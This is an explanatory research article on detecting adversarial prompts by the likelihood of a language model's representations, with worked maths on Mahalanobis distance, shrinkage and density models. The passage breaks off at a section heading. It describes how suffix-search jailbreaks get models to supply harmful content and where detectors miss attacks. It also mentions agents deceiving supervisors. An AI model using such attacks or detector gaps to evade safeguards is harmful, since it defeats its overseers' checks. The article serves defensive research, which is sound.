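# Telling adversarial prompts from natural failure-inducing inputs by the likelihood of a language model's representations

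## The two kinds of failure-inducing input and the question about them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer a question wrongly or do something their developers trained them not to do. A prompt that leads to either is a failure-inducing input. Some of these prompts are adversarial, meaning that a person wrote them, or ran a program to search for them, to make the model fail. The rest are natural failures, prompts that nobody created for that purpose.

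It may be possible to tell the two apart by the model's internal activity. A researcher can record this activity on many ordinary prompts, fit a statistical description to the recordings, and compute how probable the activity on a new prompt is under that description. A low probability would point to an attack if attacks drive the model into states that ordinary use rarely produces and natural failures do not. Both conditions need evidence, because natural failures might also produce improbable activity and some attacks might not.

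### An attack and a mistake

A chatbot that normally refuses a request, such as one for instructions to build a weapon, may comply when the request is followed by a suffix that looks like garbage, made up of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code. A program finds the suffix by trial and error, swapping one token after another (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model reads as a unit) and keeping the swaps that make a compliant answer more probable. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, describes how the model opens its reply with an affirmative phrase and goes on to supply the harmful content. Without the suffix, models can recognise the same request as harmful.

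An ordinary question can lead a model to make a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday in one plain sentence, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. On their account, the question does not have to be odd to cause such errors, because a birthday is an arbitrary fact with no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has not yet been fine-tuned to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

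### What a detector measures

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position using information from other positions. A representation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Detectors often use the last position, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt, but they can also combine several positions. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers tried to prevent), computes its score from representations at different layers and token positions.

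A representation is unusual only relative to a reference set, the collection of ordinary prompts whose representations define what is usual. In *Revisiting JBShield*, the "legitimate" prompts in this set include harmful requests as well as harmless ones. A blunt request for something dangerous therefore counts as usual, and only the adversarially modified version is meant to stand out. If the reference set had held only harmless prompts, the blunt request might have stood out too. The representation likelihood is the probability density that a statistical model of the reference set assigns to a new representation. A common stand-in is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from the reference mean, scaled by how much the reference set varies in each direction.

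People easily confuse the likelihood of representations with perplexity, which measures how improbable the text itself is under a language model. The model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. The garbage suffix has a very high perplexity, unlike the birthday question. But an attack that reads as ordinary language can also have low perplexity. This is one reason to examine representations, since text that looks normal may still produce an unusual internal state.

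Either kind of score becomes a detector once someone sets a threshold and flags everything beyond it. Meng and Chen (2017) set the threshold for *MagNet*, a defence for image classifiers, using only normal examples. They decide what rate of false alarms is tolerable, then choose a threshold that keeps the rate on held-out normal examples below that limit. This requires no examples of attacks, which is useful when future attacks are unknown.

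Suppose a detector gives three attacks unusualness scores of 9, 7 and 4, and three harmless prompts scores of 6, 3 and 2. With the threshold at 5, it flags two of the three attacks, so its recall (the share of target inputs it flags) is 67%. It also flags one of the harmless prompts, so its false-positive rate (the share of non-target inputs it flags) is 33%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 leaves recall unchanged but lowers the false-positive rate to zero. Because both figures depend on the threshold, recall is nearly meaningless without the false-positive rate.

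AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a random target input scores as more unusual than a random non-target input. In the toy case, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC is about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value well below that means the targets look more ordinary than the other inputs.

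AUROC stays the same whether harmless prompts equal the attacks in number or outnumber them ten thousand to one. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) presents this as a desirable property. But Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warn that AUROC is not ideal when one class is far more common than the other. Their warning applies here because attacks are rare in most traffic.

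### Three meanings of "adversarial"

The measures are standard. The word "adversarial" is not, and the answer to the likelihood question depends on what it means.

The term "adversarial example" can refer to the intent of whoever produced the input. Goodfellow, who coined the term in work on image recognition, concedes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that it has no standard definition, but prefers to apply it to inputs that an attacker produces on purpose to make a model go wrong. This definition includes an unaltered phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", because Goodfellow had looked for a setting that would fool the model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt the same definition and explain that an example is adversarial because "an adversary supplied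 it, not that the example itself is somehow special". If that is right, an adversarial input may have nothing unusual about it for a detector to find.

Other researchers define the term by the process that produced the input. *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?* (2016) treats adversarial images as the output of a computation, so it uses a separate name, "natural adversarial images", for unaltered photographs that a classifier gets wrong but would get right after an imperceptible change. *SoK* (2024), a systematisation of what attackers can know, requires that someone "specifically crafted" the input and that it caused the intended failure. Goodfellow does not require success, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Process and intent usually go together, but a process can leave marks on the text, as the suffix search does, while a bad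 intention may leave none.

Meng and Chen define adversarial inputs partly by their improbability. They suppose that each task has an ordinary source of data, which produces an input *x* with probability *p*(*x*). An input is natural if *p*(*x*) is not negligible, and adversarial if it is not natural and the classifier gets it wrong. They treat mistakes on natural inputs as ordinary testing errors, which are signs that the classifier generalises poorly. They say they include the probability condition to restrict the term to inputs that an attacker generated artificially, so improbability serves as a proxy for how the input was made. *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, similarly classifies adversarial examples as intentional anomalies.

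The likelihood question is supposed to test that substitution. If "adversarial" means "improbable in ordinary use", then a good enough measure of improbability will separate adversarial prompts from natural failures by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. An experiment can answer the question only if intent or process determines which prompts are adversarial, and likelihood is then tested as a predictor of that classification.

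The prompt "Is there a seahorse emoji?" can be natural or adversarial depending on the definition used. No such emoji has ever existed, though many people remember one. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* traces the failure to October 2024, when users noticed that chatbots would say the emoji exists and then repeatedly correct themselves. Not all chatbots did this; heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI handled the question without trouble. Someone who half remembers the emoji and asks about it isn't trying to cause a failure, so by intent the failure is natural. In September 2025, after a screenshot of ChatGPT failing on the question spread, people began deliberately asking other models, which led to SeahorseBench, a benchmark that scores how delusional the replies are. By intent, the same question is now adversarial,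 or nearly so, since these people wanted to see which models would fail but didn't necessarily want them to. By process, its classification hasn't changed, because no one generated or altered the string. If anything, the question became less improbable as the joke spread and more people typed it into chatbots, which would make it less adversarial under a definition based on improbability.

If the model and the rest of the conversation are held fixed, the same characters produce the same representation whoever types them, so no score based on that representation can tell the curious user from the prankster. A likelihood score might detect the trace that an attacker's process tends to leave in a prompt, but a prompt borrowed from ordinary use carries no such trace. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) concludes that "adversarial intent leaves stable latent-space signatures". Jailbreaks may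 well have stable signatures, but to tie those signatures to intent, someone would have to show that prompts that cause failures without adversarial intent lack them.

### Where the question comes from

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to research areas for a call for proposals in technical AI safety, expresses a wish for a measurable notion of a "natural" bad input. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to give roughly $40 million in grants over five months across 21 research areas, according to its announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*.

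Open Philanthropy marked "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment" as one of its favourite areas. It asked for inputs on which models break their developers' specifications, and it preferred inputs that trigger the bad behaviour by accident to inputs that contain instructions to do harm. It suggested identifying accidental inputs either by going through inputs that a model had received in real use, in a setting that excludes adversarial ones, or by requiring low perplexity. It also asked for work that would develop the concept "more thoroughly and quantitatively" and weigh the pros and cons of different definitions.

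Neither idea is enough on its own. Filtering real usage works where the setting keeps attackers out, such as a tool that only a company's staff can reach. In open traffic it is circular, because one has to know which inputs are adversarial before one can exclude them. Low perplexity doesn't require that knowledge, but it tests only the text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity without any attack. Readable attacks, meanwhile, pass the test. Representation likelihood is a natural third candidate. It is quantitative, like perplexity, and its standard for what is ordinary is based on real use, provided that the reference set contains no attacks.

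Open Philanthropy was also interested in a narrower set of accidents than the term "natural failure" covers. It wanted competent violations, in which a model effectively pursues an undesirable goal, and it excluded hallucinations and honest mistakes, which it expected to fade as models improve. An AI agent that deceives its supervisor without being prompted to would have qualified, but a model that gets Kalai's birthday wrong would not. Both are natural failures, but there is no obvious reason why they should lie in the same region of a model's representation space.

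Another part of the same guide gives a reason to think they might not. It discusses latent adversarial training, in which developers search for internal activations, rather than prompts, that trigger bad behaviour, then train the model against them. The search normally stays inside a small ball around recorded activations. Open Philanthropy objected that some inputs could produce activations far from those of the training data, and suspected that this was especially likely for inputs that cause rare, egregious behaviour. It suggested replacing the ball with an ellipsoid stretched to match how real activations vary, which is the geometry behind the Mahalanobis distance. The suspicion is a conjecture without measurements to support it, but it covers natural inputs as well as attacks. If it holds, a natural input that causes rare, egregious behaviour would also have a low representation likelihood,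 and a detector would classify it as an attack.

Irving and colleagues (2025) encountered the same difficulty in a different problem, described in their LessWrong post *Eliciting bad contexts*. They imagine a model that behaves well in one context but would act maliciously in a related one, which the model in some sense knows about. They want a method that produces the bad context. They call this frustratingly concrete, because the task is to find a string that yields a bad result when run through the model. But jailbreaks are also such strings. If a model remains open to jailbreaks, there may always be contexts that cause bad output even though the model is not misbehaving in the sense they care about. They believe there is still a sensible notion of bad contexts "that aren't jailbreaks", but say that defining it is more subtle.

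A commenter on the post argued that it is hopeless to require that no bad context exist, because enough optimisation can make a language model produce almost any output. By one estimate the commenter cited, controlling the input vector at a single position is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. The commenter proposed looking at outputs instead, colouring every possible context red if the model's output there is bad, blue if it is good and grey if it is neither. The concern would then be a model that reaches a red context and stays in red as each further piece of text is added.

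A commenter welcomed this definition but found it incomplete because it considers only outputs. A strong jailbreak can push a model into a red region without showing that the model is misaligned. The commenter wanted to know whether the model would also end up there "under nonadversarial distributions of inputs", and asked whether anyone had seen a good matching definition for inputs. The only concrete answer in the thread was to restrict the search to plausible inputs, as judged by perplexity or a similar measure. Representation likelihood would be a candidate for such a measure. UK AISI's *Interpretability* agenda has since listed the wider problem as an open research question, partly because a solution could supply training data that more closely resembles real deployment.

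### Why it matters which kind it is

Developers should respond differently to attacks and natural failures. To stop an attacker, a developer can filter the offending strings, limit access, close accounts or train the model to resist the technique. An attack is weak evidence about what happens to other users, because a program that tries thousands of suffixes will find failures that ordinary users might never meet. A natural failure involves nobody to block, and it is evidence about how the model behaves in ordinary use, where it will presumably happen again. Open Philanthropy described this as a distinction between security and safety, and said that it cared more about safety.

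The line between natural and adversarial inputs is not fixed. Goodfellow observes that an attacker can look for a single input that causes a mistake and then send it every time, so a natural failure becomes a security problem once somebody finds a use for it. Attackers, unlike accidents, also respond to defences. Gilmer and colleagues make this argument in statistical terms. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the method defines a fixed distribution of inputs that a defender can learn to detect, but no such distribution exists if the attacker can tailor the inputs to the defender's model.

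### Two tasks for one score

People can use a likelihood score for two tasks, and success at one does not carry over to the other. The first is sorting known failures. A developer has a set of prompts on which the model has already gone wrong and wants to know which were attacks. The targets are adversarial prompts, the non-targets are natural failures, and prompts that the model handled well are excluded. The second task is detecting attacks among all prompts as they arrive. The targets are again adversarial prompts, but the non-targets are everything else that users send, nearly all of which is harmless.

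If attacks have unusual representations and natural failures look ordinary, as the birthday question plausibly does, sorting will go well. Spotting may still go badly, because ordinary traffic includes pasted error logs, rare languages and half-finished spreadsheets, which can look as unusual as any attack without causing a failure. With that much traffic, even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are real attacks. If Open Philanthropy's suspicion is correct and serious accidents also have unusual representations, sorting fails because both kinds of failure look unusual. Spotting could still work, because such accidents are rare and add few false alarms.

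Neither task is the same as predicting whether the model will fail. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting errors and detecting unusual inputs as separate questions. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) shows how easily the two are confused, because the AUROC formula is the same for both and only the label changes, from "the classifier was wrong" to "the input is an outlier". A score that misses every natural failure is what one wants for sorting adversarial prompts from natural failures, but it would be useless as a general alarm for errors.

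The attacks also differ between the tasks. A set of known failures contains only attacks that worked, while incoming traffic also contains ones that didn't. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compares five ways of reading a model's internal state to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will process, such as an email or a web page. On both models studied, methods trained to detect the presence of an injection, or of concepts related to attacks, generally separated unsuccessful injections from harmless inputs more strongly than they separated successful ones. Methods that track whether the injection has diverted the model's attention, or has confused it about who is speaking, did better on successful injections. A detector that does well on a test set with many failed attacks could therefore do noticeably worse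 on successful ones, which are the only attacks that sorting has to handle.

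## How the likelihood of a representation is estimated

To build a likelihood detector, a developer chooses the reference set, the layer and the token positions, then runs the model and stores the resulting vectors. The developer then reduces the vectors' dimensions or adjusts the covariance estimate to keep the fit manageable, and fits a density. Finally, the developer uses ordinary prompts kept out of the fit to set a threshold.

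Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, describes a simple detector that uses 200 harmless instructions from a public collection as its reference set. For each instruction, Llorente-Saguer runs a small Qwen model and keeps the vector at the last token of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the main direction of the 200 vectors. Llorente-Saguer then reduces each vector to its angle from that direction and fits a bell curve to the 200 angles. A new prompt's score is the negative logarithm of the curve's density at that prompt's angle.

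In one of the models, the angles for ordinary prompts average 1.17 radians, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. Blunt harmful requests average 1.80, about 2.3 standard deviations higher. In another model, harmful requests have smaller angles than ordinary prompts, but the score still flags them because it depends only on the distance from the average. The score is based on the likelihood of the angle alone, so changes to the vector that leave the angle the same don't affect it, whereas most detectors use more of the vector.

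### Reference set, layer and position

Reference sets vary widely in size. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) used about 206,000 safe examples per model. But size doesn't make up for the wrong contents. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) tested whether a detector would flag memos as unfamiliar to a document classifier, and got an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The reference set turned out to contain memos. When Balachandran removed them from both the reference set and the classifier's training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A reference set taken from chat logs carries the same risk, because any attacks in the logs would be treated as ordinary inputs.

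A reference set can also be too narrow. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it named a character like "Bob". They fitted detectors to easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Alice and Bob questions. In one science quiz, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Nearly every test question therefore differed from the reference set in its correct answer, whichever character it named.

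The vectors usually come from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to. Chen and colleagues used a mid-to-late layer, such as layer 25 in Llama 3 8B, without tuning the choice. Llorente-Saguer tried all 24 layers and kept the one that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in the evaluation set. The choice of layer made little difference, since the best beat the worst by less than 0.08 AUROC, but making it this way used harmful examples to configure a detector that is supposed to need none.

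Methods commonly use the representation at the last token of the prompt. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, worked better with the last token than with an average over all tokens in three of four settings. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does average over tokens. It takes the vectors from a small separate guard model instead of the chatbot it protects, so its score measures how unusual an input is for the guard model. Chen and colleagues use the last token of the model's response, so their score describes the prompt and the answer together and can be computed only after the model has finished answering.

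Some developers also rescale the vectors. According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), a study of image classifiers, differences in vector length violate the Gaussian model's assumptions and worsen detection. Llorente-Saguer's angle avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on length.

### The Gaussian and the Mahalanobis distance

The standard density is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. Fitting it means estimating two things from the reference set: the mean μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. For a vector *x* with *d* coordinates, the log-likelihood is

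log *p*(*x*) = −½ *D*(*x*)² − ½ log det Σ − ½ *d* log 2π

where

*D*(*x*)² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

and *D* is the Mahalanobis distance. After the fit, Σ and *d* are the same for every new prompt, so only *D* changes from one prompt to the next, and the log-likelihood falls whenever *D* rises. Ranking prompts by likelihood, from most to least likely, therefore gives exactly the same order as ranking them by Mahalanobis distance, from nearest to farthest. The AUROC is the same too. This holds for one fixed Gaussian. Between two Gaussians with different covariances, the determinant terms differ, and distance alone can give a different order.

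Suppose a two-dimensional Gaussian has mean (0, 0), no correlation, and variances of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, so its standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The point (3, 0) is 3 units from the mean, or 1.5 horizontal standard deviations, so its Mahalanobis distance *D* is 1.5. The point (0, 1.5) is 1.5 units from the mean, or 3 vertical standard deviations, so its *D* is 3. The determinant of the covariance matrix is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and its logarithm is zero, so the log-likelihood is −log(2π) − *D*²/2. This gives −1.84 − 1.125 = −2.96 for (3, 0) and −1.84 − 4.5 = −6.34 for (0, 1.5). The difference is 3.375, so (0, 1.5) is about e^3.375 ≈ 29 times less likely than (3, 0), even though it is closer to the mean.

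The coordinates of actual representation vectors are correlated, but rotating the axes can always remove the correlations. The squared distance is then the sum, over the new axes, of the squared displacement along each axis divided by the variance along that axis. A small displacement in a direction where the representations of ordinary prompts barely vary can therefore add more to the distance than a large displacement in a direction where they vary widely.

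Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, compared directions in the 512-dimensional representations of an image classifier. The nine directions with the most variance were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, as good as all 512, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But for detecting images from a different dataset, the Mahalanobis distance computed on those 503 directions alone reached an AUROC of 0.939, the same as the full distance. Keeping only the few principal components with the most variance, the obvious way to cut dimensions, may therefore discard the directions in which unusual inputs stand out.

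### Fewer prompts than dimensions

Low-variance directions are also the hardest to estimate. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, explain that a covariance matrix estimated from *n* examples in *d* dimensions has a rank of at most *n* − 1 or *d*, whichever is smaller. If Llorente-Saguer had kept all 1,024 coordinates, 200 prompts would have varied along at most 199 directions. The estimated variance in the other 825 would have been zero, although ordinary prompts surely vary there too. The distance could not have been computed, because its formula divides by these variances, and neither could the density, because the determinant of the covariance matrix would also have been zero.

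Suppose the reference set in the two-coordinate example holds only two prompts, at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The estimated variances are 4 and 0, so computing the distance to (0, 1.5) involves dividing by zero. A pseudoinverse avoids this by skipping the directions with no estimated variance. Johnston and colleagues did something similar for one of their scores, projecting the data onto the directions in which the reference set varied. But this ignores any departure in the other directions, so (0, 1.5) gets a distance of zero, as if it were typical of the reference set.

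If there are only slightly more prompts than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix is invertible but inaccurate. Its smallest variances tend to be too small, and dividing by them makes harmless variation look extreme.

Shrinkage repairs this by blending the estimate with a simple matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) Σ + α (tr Σ / *d*) *I*

Here tr Σ / *d* is the average variance, *I* is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. The variance in every direction moves part of the way towards the average, so none stays at zero. With the two reference prompts above, the average variance is 2. Setting α to 0.1 changes the variances from 4 and 0 to 3.8 and 0.2, and the distance to (0, 1.5) becomes about 3.4, close to the distance of 3 in the original example.

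Shrinkage makes an already good estimate worse. Applied to the correct variances of 4 and 0.25, the same α makes (0, 1.5) only about 4 times less likely than (3, 0), instead of 29 times. At α = 1 the score is plain distance, so (3, 0) becomes the less likely point. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) uses a related estimator that also sets α automatically.

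Talur and colleagues measured how the number of examples and shrinkage affect detection with RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional features, in a task where a chatbot has to recognise requests outside its domain. Using the same fine-tuned model throughout, they got an AUROC of 0.85 when they estimated the covariance from 60 examples and 0.99 when they used about 30,000, so the lower score came from the covariance estimate rather than the features. In the hardest setting, with 15 examples, shrinkage with α = 0.1 raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.95. With 1,500 examples, about twice the number of dimensions, shrinkage made no difference. In *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation* (2026), 100 brain scans in 200 dimensions gave no likelihood without shrinkage, but each of three shrinkage methods produced one.

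Another remedy is to estimate fewer numbers. In Talur and colleagues' tests, keeping only the variances and setting every covariance to zero worked about as well as shrinkage when examples were scarce. In *PROOD*, Tint (2025) joins a prompt's vector to the response's vector. The full covariance matrix would have over 8 million entries, which Tint judges infeasible to learn, so Tint keeps only the variances and the covariances between matching coordinates of the two vectors, and assumes the rest are zero.

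### Alternatives to a single Gaussian

A single Gaussian assumes that the representations of ordinary prompts form one ellipsoidal cloud. This is a strong assumption when those prompts include recipes, code and homework in several languages. Alternative methods relax it, but many do not produce a density.

| Method | What it assumes or needs | Main cost | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | One ellipsoidal cloud | Estimating the covariance | A density |
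| Minimum distance to several clusters | Clusters of the same shape | Labels or a clustering step | A score close to a mixture's log density |
| Relative or contrastive score | A second distribution for comparison | Data for that distribution | At best a likelihood ratio |
| Gaussian mixture | Several ellipsoidal clouds | Choosing their number; usually a covariance for each | A density |
| Local outlier factor | Informative distances to neighbours | Storing and searching the reference set | A score |
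| Autoencoder | Ordinary vectors that compress well | Training a network | A score, or a lower bound if variational |
| Normalizing flow | An invertible map to a simple distribution | Restricted architecture | A density |
| Diffusion model | Enough data to learn to remove noise | A large training run and slow evaluation | A density by numerical integration, a bound with suitable loss weights, otherwise a score |

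The minimum-distance score is the distance from a new vector to the nearest of several cluster means, usually with one covariance shared by all clusters. Yang and colleagues use two clusters, the safe and the unsafe prompts that their guard was trained on, and flag any input that is far from both. With *K* equally common clusters, the score tracks the log density of the whole mixture to within log *K*, or 0.69 for two clusters, because the nearest cluster supplies at least 1/*K* of the total density at any point. Using separate clusters may add little, since Kamoi and Kobayashi dropped the classes from such a score, fitted a single Gaussian instead, and got almost the same performance.

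A Gaussian mixture gives a true density and lets each cloud have its own shape. But each cloud's covariance must be estimated from only that cloud's share of the prompts, so the shortage described above returns. A mixture reached an average AUROC of 0.903 across the five larger models Chen and colleagues tested, compared with 0.893 for a single Gaussian.

Relative scores compare two distances. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) fits one Gaussian to each class of ordinary data and a background Gaussian to all the data. The score is an input's distance to the nearest class Gaussian minus its distance to the background Gaussian. The subtraction is meant to cancel variation that all the data share. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version on language models, found that it performed poorly, and dropped it.

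A representation can also be compared with the target class itself. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the model's vectors as it writes its reply, and subtracts their distance to a cloud of malicious instructions from their distance to a cloud of benign ones. It estimates the clouds from 10,000 malicious and 8,000 benign instructions. Tint takes the ratio of the likelihoods under two Gaussians, one for the unwanted category and one for everything else. Scores like these indicate which of two descriptions fits better, so a vector that fits neither can still get a reassuring value.

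The local outlier factor assumes no overall shape for the distribution of reference vectors. It compares the density of reference vectors around the new vector with the density around its neighbours, and gives a high score if the new vector's surroundings are much sparser. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, its results correlated at 0.97 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, so the added flexibility changed little.

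An autoencoder is a network that compresses a vector into a smaller code and reconstructs the vector from it. After training on ordinary vectors, it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error is used as a score of how unfamiliar a vector is. This error is not a probability density, and it is low for any unfamiliar vectors the autoencoder happens to reconstruct well, so those go undetected. A variational autoencoder, which treats the code as random, gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

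Chen and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, which has many more features than the vector has coordinates but activates only a few at a time, around 100 of 16,384 in some of their models. Similar safe inputs activate largely the same features. On Llama 3 8B, a median of 22 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation within a group of such inputs. This is another way to deal with having too many dimensions, because the detector needs to model only the few that matter near each input. One version of their score is a reconstruction error, and the other is the distance to the centre of the nearest group, counting only frequently active features.

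A normalizing flow gives an exact density for vectors with a complicated distribution. It learns an invertible function *f* that turns them into vectors with a simple distribution *q*, such as a standard bell curve. The density is then

log *p*(*x*) = log *q*(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

where the last term corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes space around *x*. The worked example is already a very simple flow. Divide the horizontal coordinate by 2 and the vertical one by 0.5, and (0, 1.5) becomes (0, 3). The halving and the doubling cancel, the correction is zero, and the standard bell curve gives −6.34 as before. A trained flow replaces these two divisions with a learned, curved transformation.

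Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker (2019), in their review *Normalizing Flows*, present exact density evaluation as the advantage of flows over other generative models. According to *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024), this requires the whole network to be invertible and the factor by which it stretches volume to be easy to compute. An exact density can still fail to distinguish adversarial inputs. In *DAAIN* (2021), a flow fitted to an image network's activations did not give adversarial inputs a lower likelihood than normal ones.

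### Diffusion models of activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues avoid the invertibility requirement with a diffusion model in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026). They mix a real vector *z*₀ with random noise ε in varying proportions, *z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*z*₀ + *t*ε, and train a network to predict ε − *z*₀ from the mixture. To generate a new vector, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

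The generative models were trained on vectors that Llama models computed from a billion tokens of web text. The vectors came from the middle layer, at every position except the marker that opens each document. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one high-end processor. The generated vectors closely resembled real ones. The best model for the smaller Llama scored 0.53 on a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. Sampling error makes 0.22 the lowest achievable score, and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions scored 1.99.

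Luo and colleagues used the model to correct activations edited to steer the language model's behaviour, and to find units that respond to single concepts. They did not use it to score likelihood, though they mention as a future direction that a high loss might flag unusual activations. *UniSteer* (2026) trains a similar model for steering, and *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to models of proteins. *The Energy of Falsehood* (2026) has "diffusion model likelihoods" in its title, but it adds noise to a written claim, lets a text model restore it, and scores how strongly the result contradicts the original. Nobody appears to have published a test of a diffusion model's likelihoods as a detector on a language model's representations.

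The log density of a new vector could be computed from the model, because the model defines a continuous path between noise and data. The computation would follow the path from the vector back to the noise, take the log density there, and correct for the accumulated stretching of space along the way. *FlowGuard* (2026), which detects attempts to copy a security system by querying it, gives this formula for the density of its queries. For a vector of 4,096 coordinates, the computation would take many network evaluations, and in practice the stretching would have to be estimated by random sampling.

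The training loss is a substitute that takes less compute, because measuring how well the model predicts the noise in a given vector requires only a few evaluations. But *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* (2026) proves that the ordinary loss does not in general equal the negative log-likelihood of a single point, even for a perfectly trained model. Weighting the noise levels differently removes part of the discrepancy. With the usual weights, the loss is a score rather than a likelihood. *PsyDrift* (2026), a study of autism, also uses a score. It adds some noise to a vector, restores the vector with a diffusion model trained on healthy subjects, and measures how far the result is from the original.

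Even an exact likelihood from Luo and colleagues' model would measure how unusual an activation is compared with activations from web text, not with those from the prompts people send to a chatbot.

### Setting the threshold

As with *MagNet*, the threshold has to come from ordinary examples not used for fitting. *FlowGuard* takes it from the lower tail of the likelihoods of held-out legitimate queries.

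A threshold set using the reference prompts would be much too low, because the covariance was fitted to those same prompts. With an ordinary covariance estimate, their average squared Mahalanobis distance always equals the number of dimensions, however inaccurate the estimate. New ordinary prompts lie farther out. For Gaussian data with twice as many reference prompts as dimensions, the average squared distance of new prompts is about twice the number of dimensions, so the threshold could flag nearly all of them.

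Using held-out prompts solves this problem only if future traffic resembles them. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from their reference set, one of their detectors flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless inputs, depending on the model. Rescaling the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data reduced this to at most 4.1%, but it required labelled unsafe examples, which the original method was designed not to need.

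### Density scores and supervised probes

A supervised probe is a small classifier trained on representations from both classes, such as attacks and harmless prompts. The simplest kind separates the two classes with a flat boundary. A density score needs representations from only the ordinary class, which in this example is the harmless prompts.

Suppose that in the worked example every attack lands very close to (3, 0). That point is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and about 32% of ordinary prompts lie at least as far away in Mahalanobis distance. A density detector that flags the attacks must flag those prompts too. A probe trained on labelled attacks could flag everything to the right of 2.8 on the horizontal axis, which catches the attacks with a false-positive rate of about 8%. Now suppose a new kind of attack lands at (0, 5). Its Mahalanobis distance is 10, so the density detector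 flags it. The probe uses only the horizontal coordinate, so it misses the new attack.

Labels help a lot when the test data resembles the training data. Chen and colleagues' supervised probe told unsafe inputs from safe ones with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, beating their unsupervised methods by 0.04 to 0.08 on the larger models. They argue that the unsupervised methods' lower performance is acceptable where new kinds of attack keep appearing. Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 settings outside chatbots, where a classifier trained with labels recovered the signal almost perfectly and no unsupervised detector matched it. A probe's success at detecting attacks is therefore weak evidence that their representations are unlikely, because it shows that the representations differ in some way from those of safe inputs, but not that they lie outside the ordinary range.

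Contrastive scores belong with the probes. If the two Gaussians share a covariance, subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels the squared terms and leaves a weighted sum of the coordinates, which is a linear probe. Labels can also affect a distance score through earlier training. Yang and colleagues trained their guard with example jailbreaks before measuring any distances, so the space in which they looked for outliers had already been shaped by attacks.

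A probe would need labelled examples of both adversarial prompts and natural failures to sort failures already found. A developer can produce adversarial prompts in bulk by running an attack program. Natural failures are harder to collect because nobody makes them on purpose, and a probe trained on only a few kinds could misclassify the rest.

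## Theory: what a low likelihood can and cannot show

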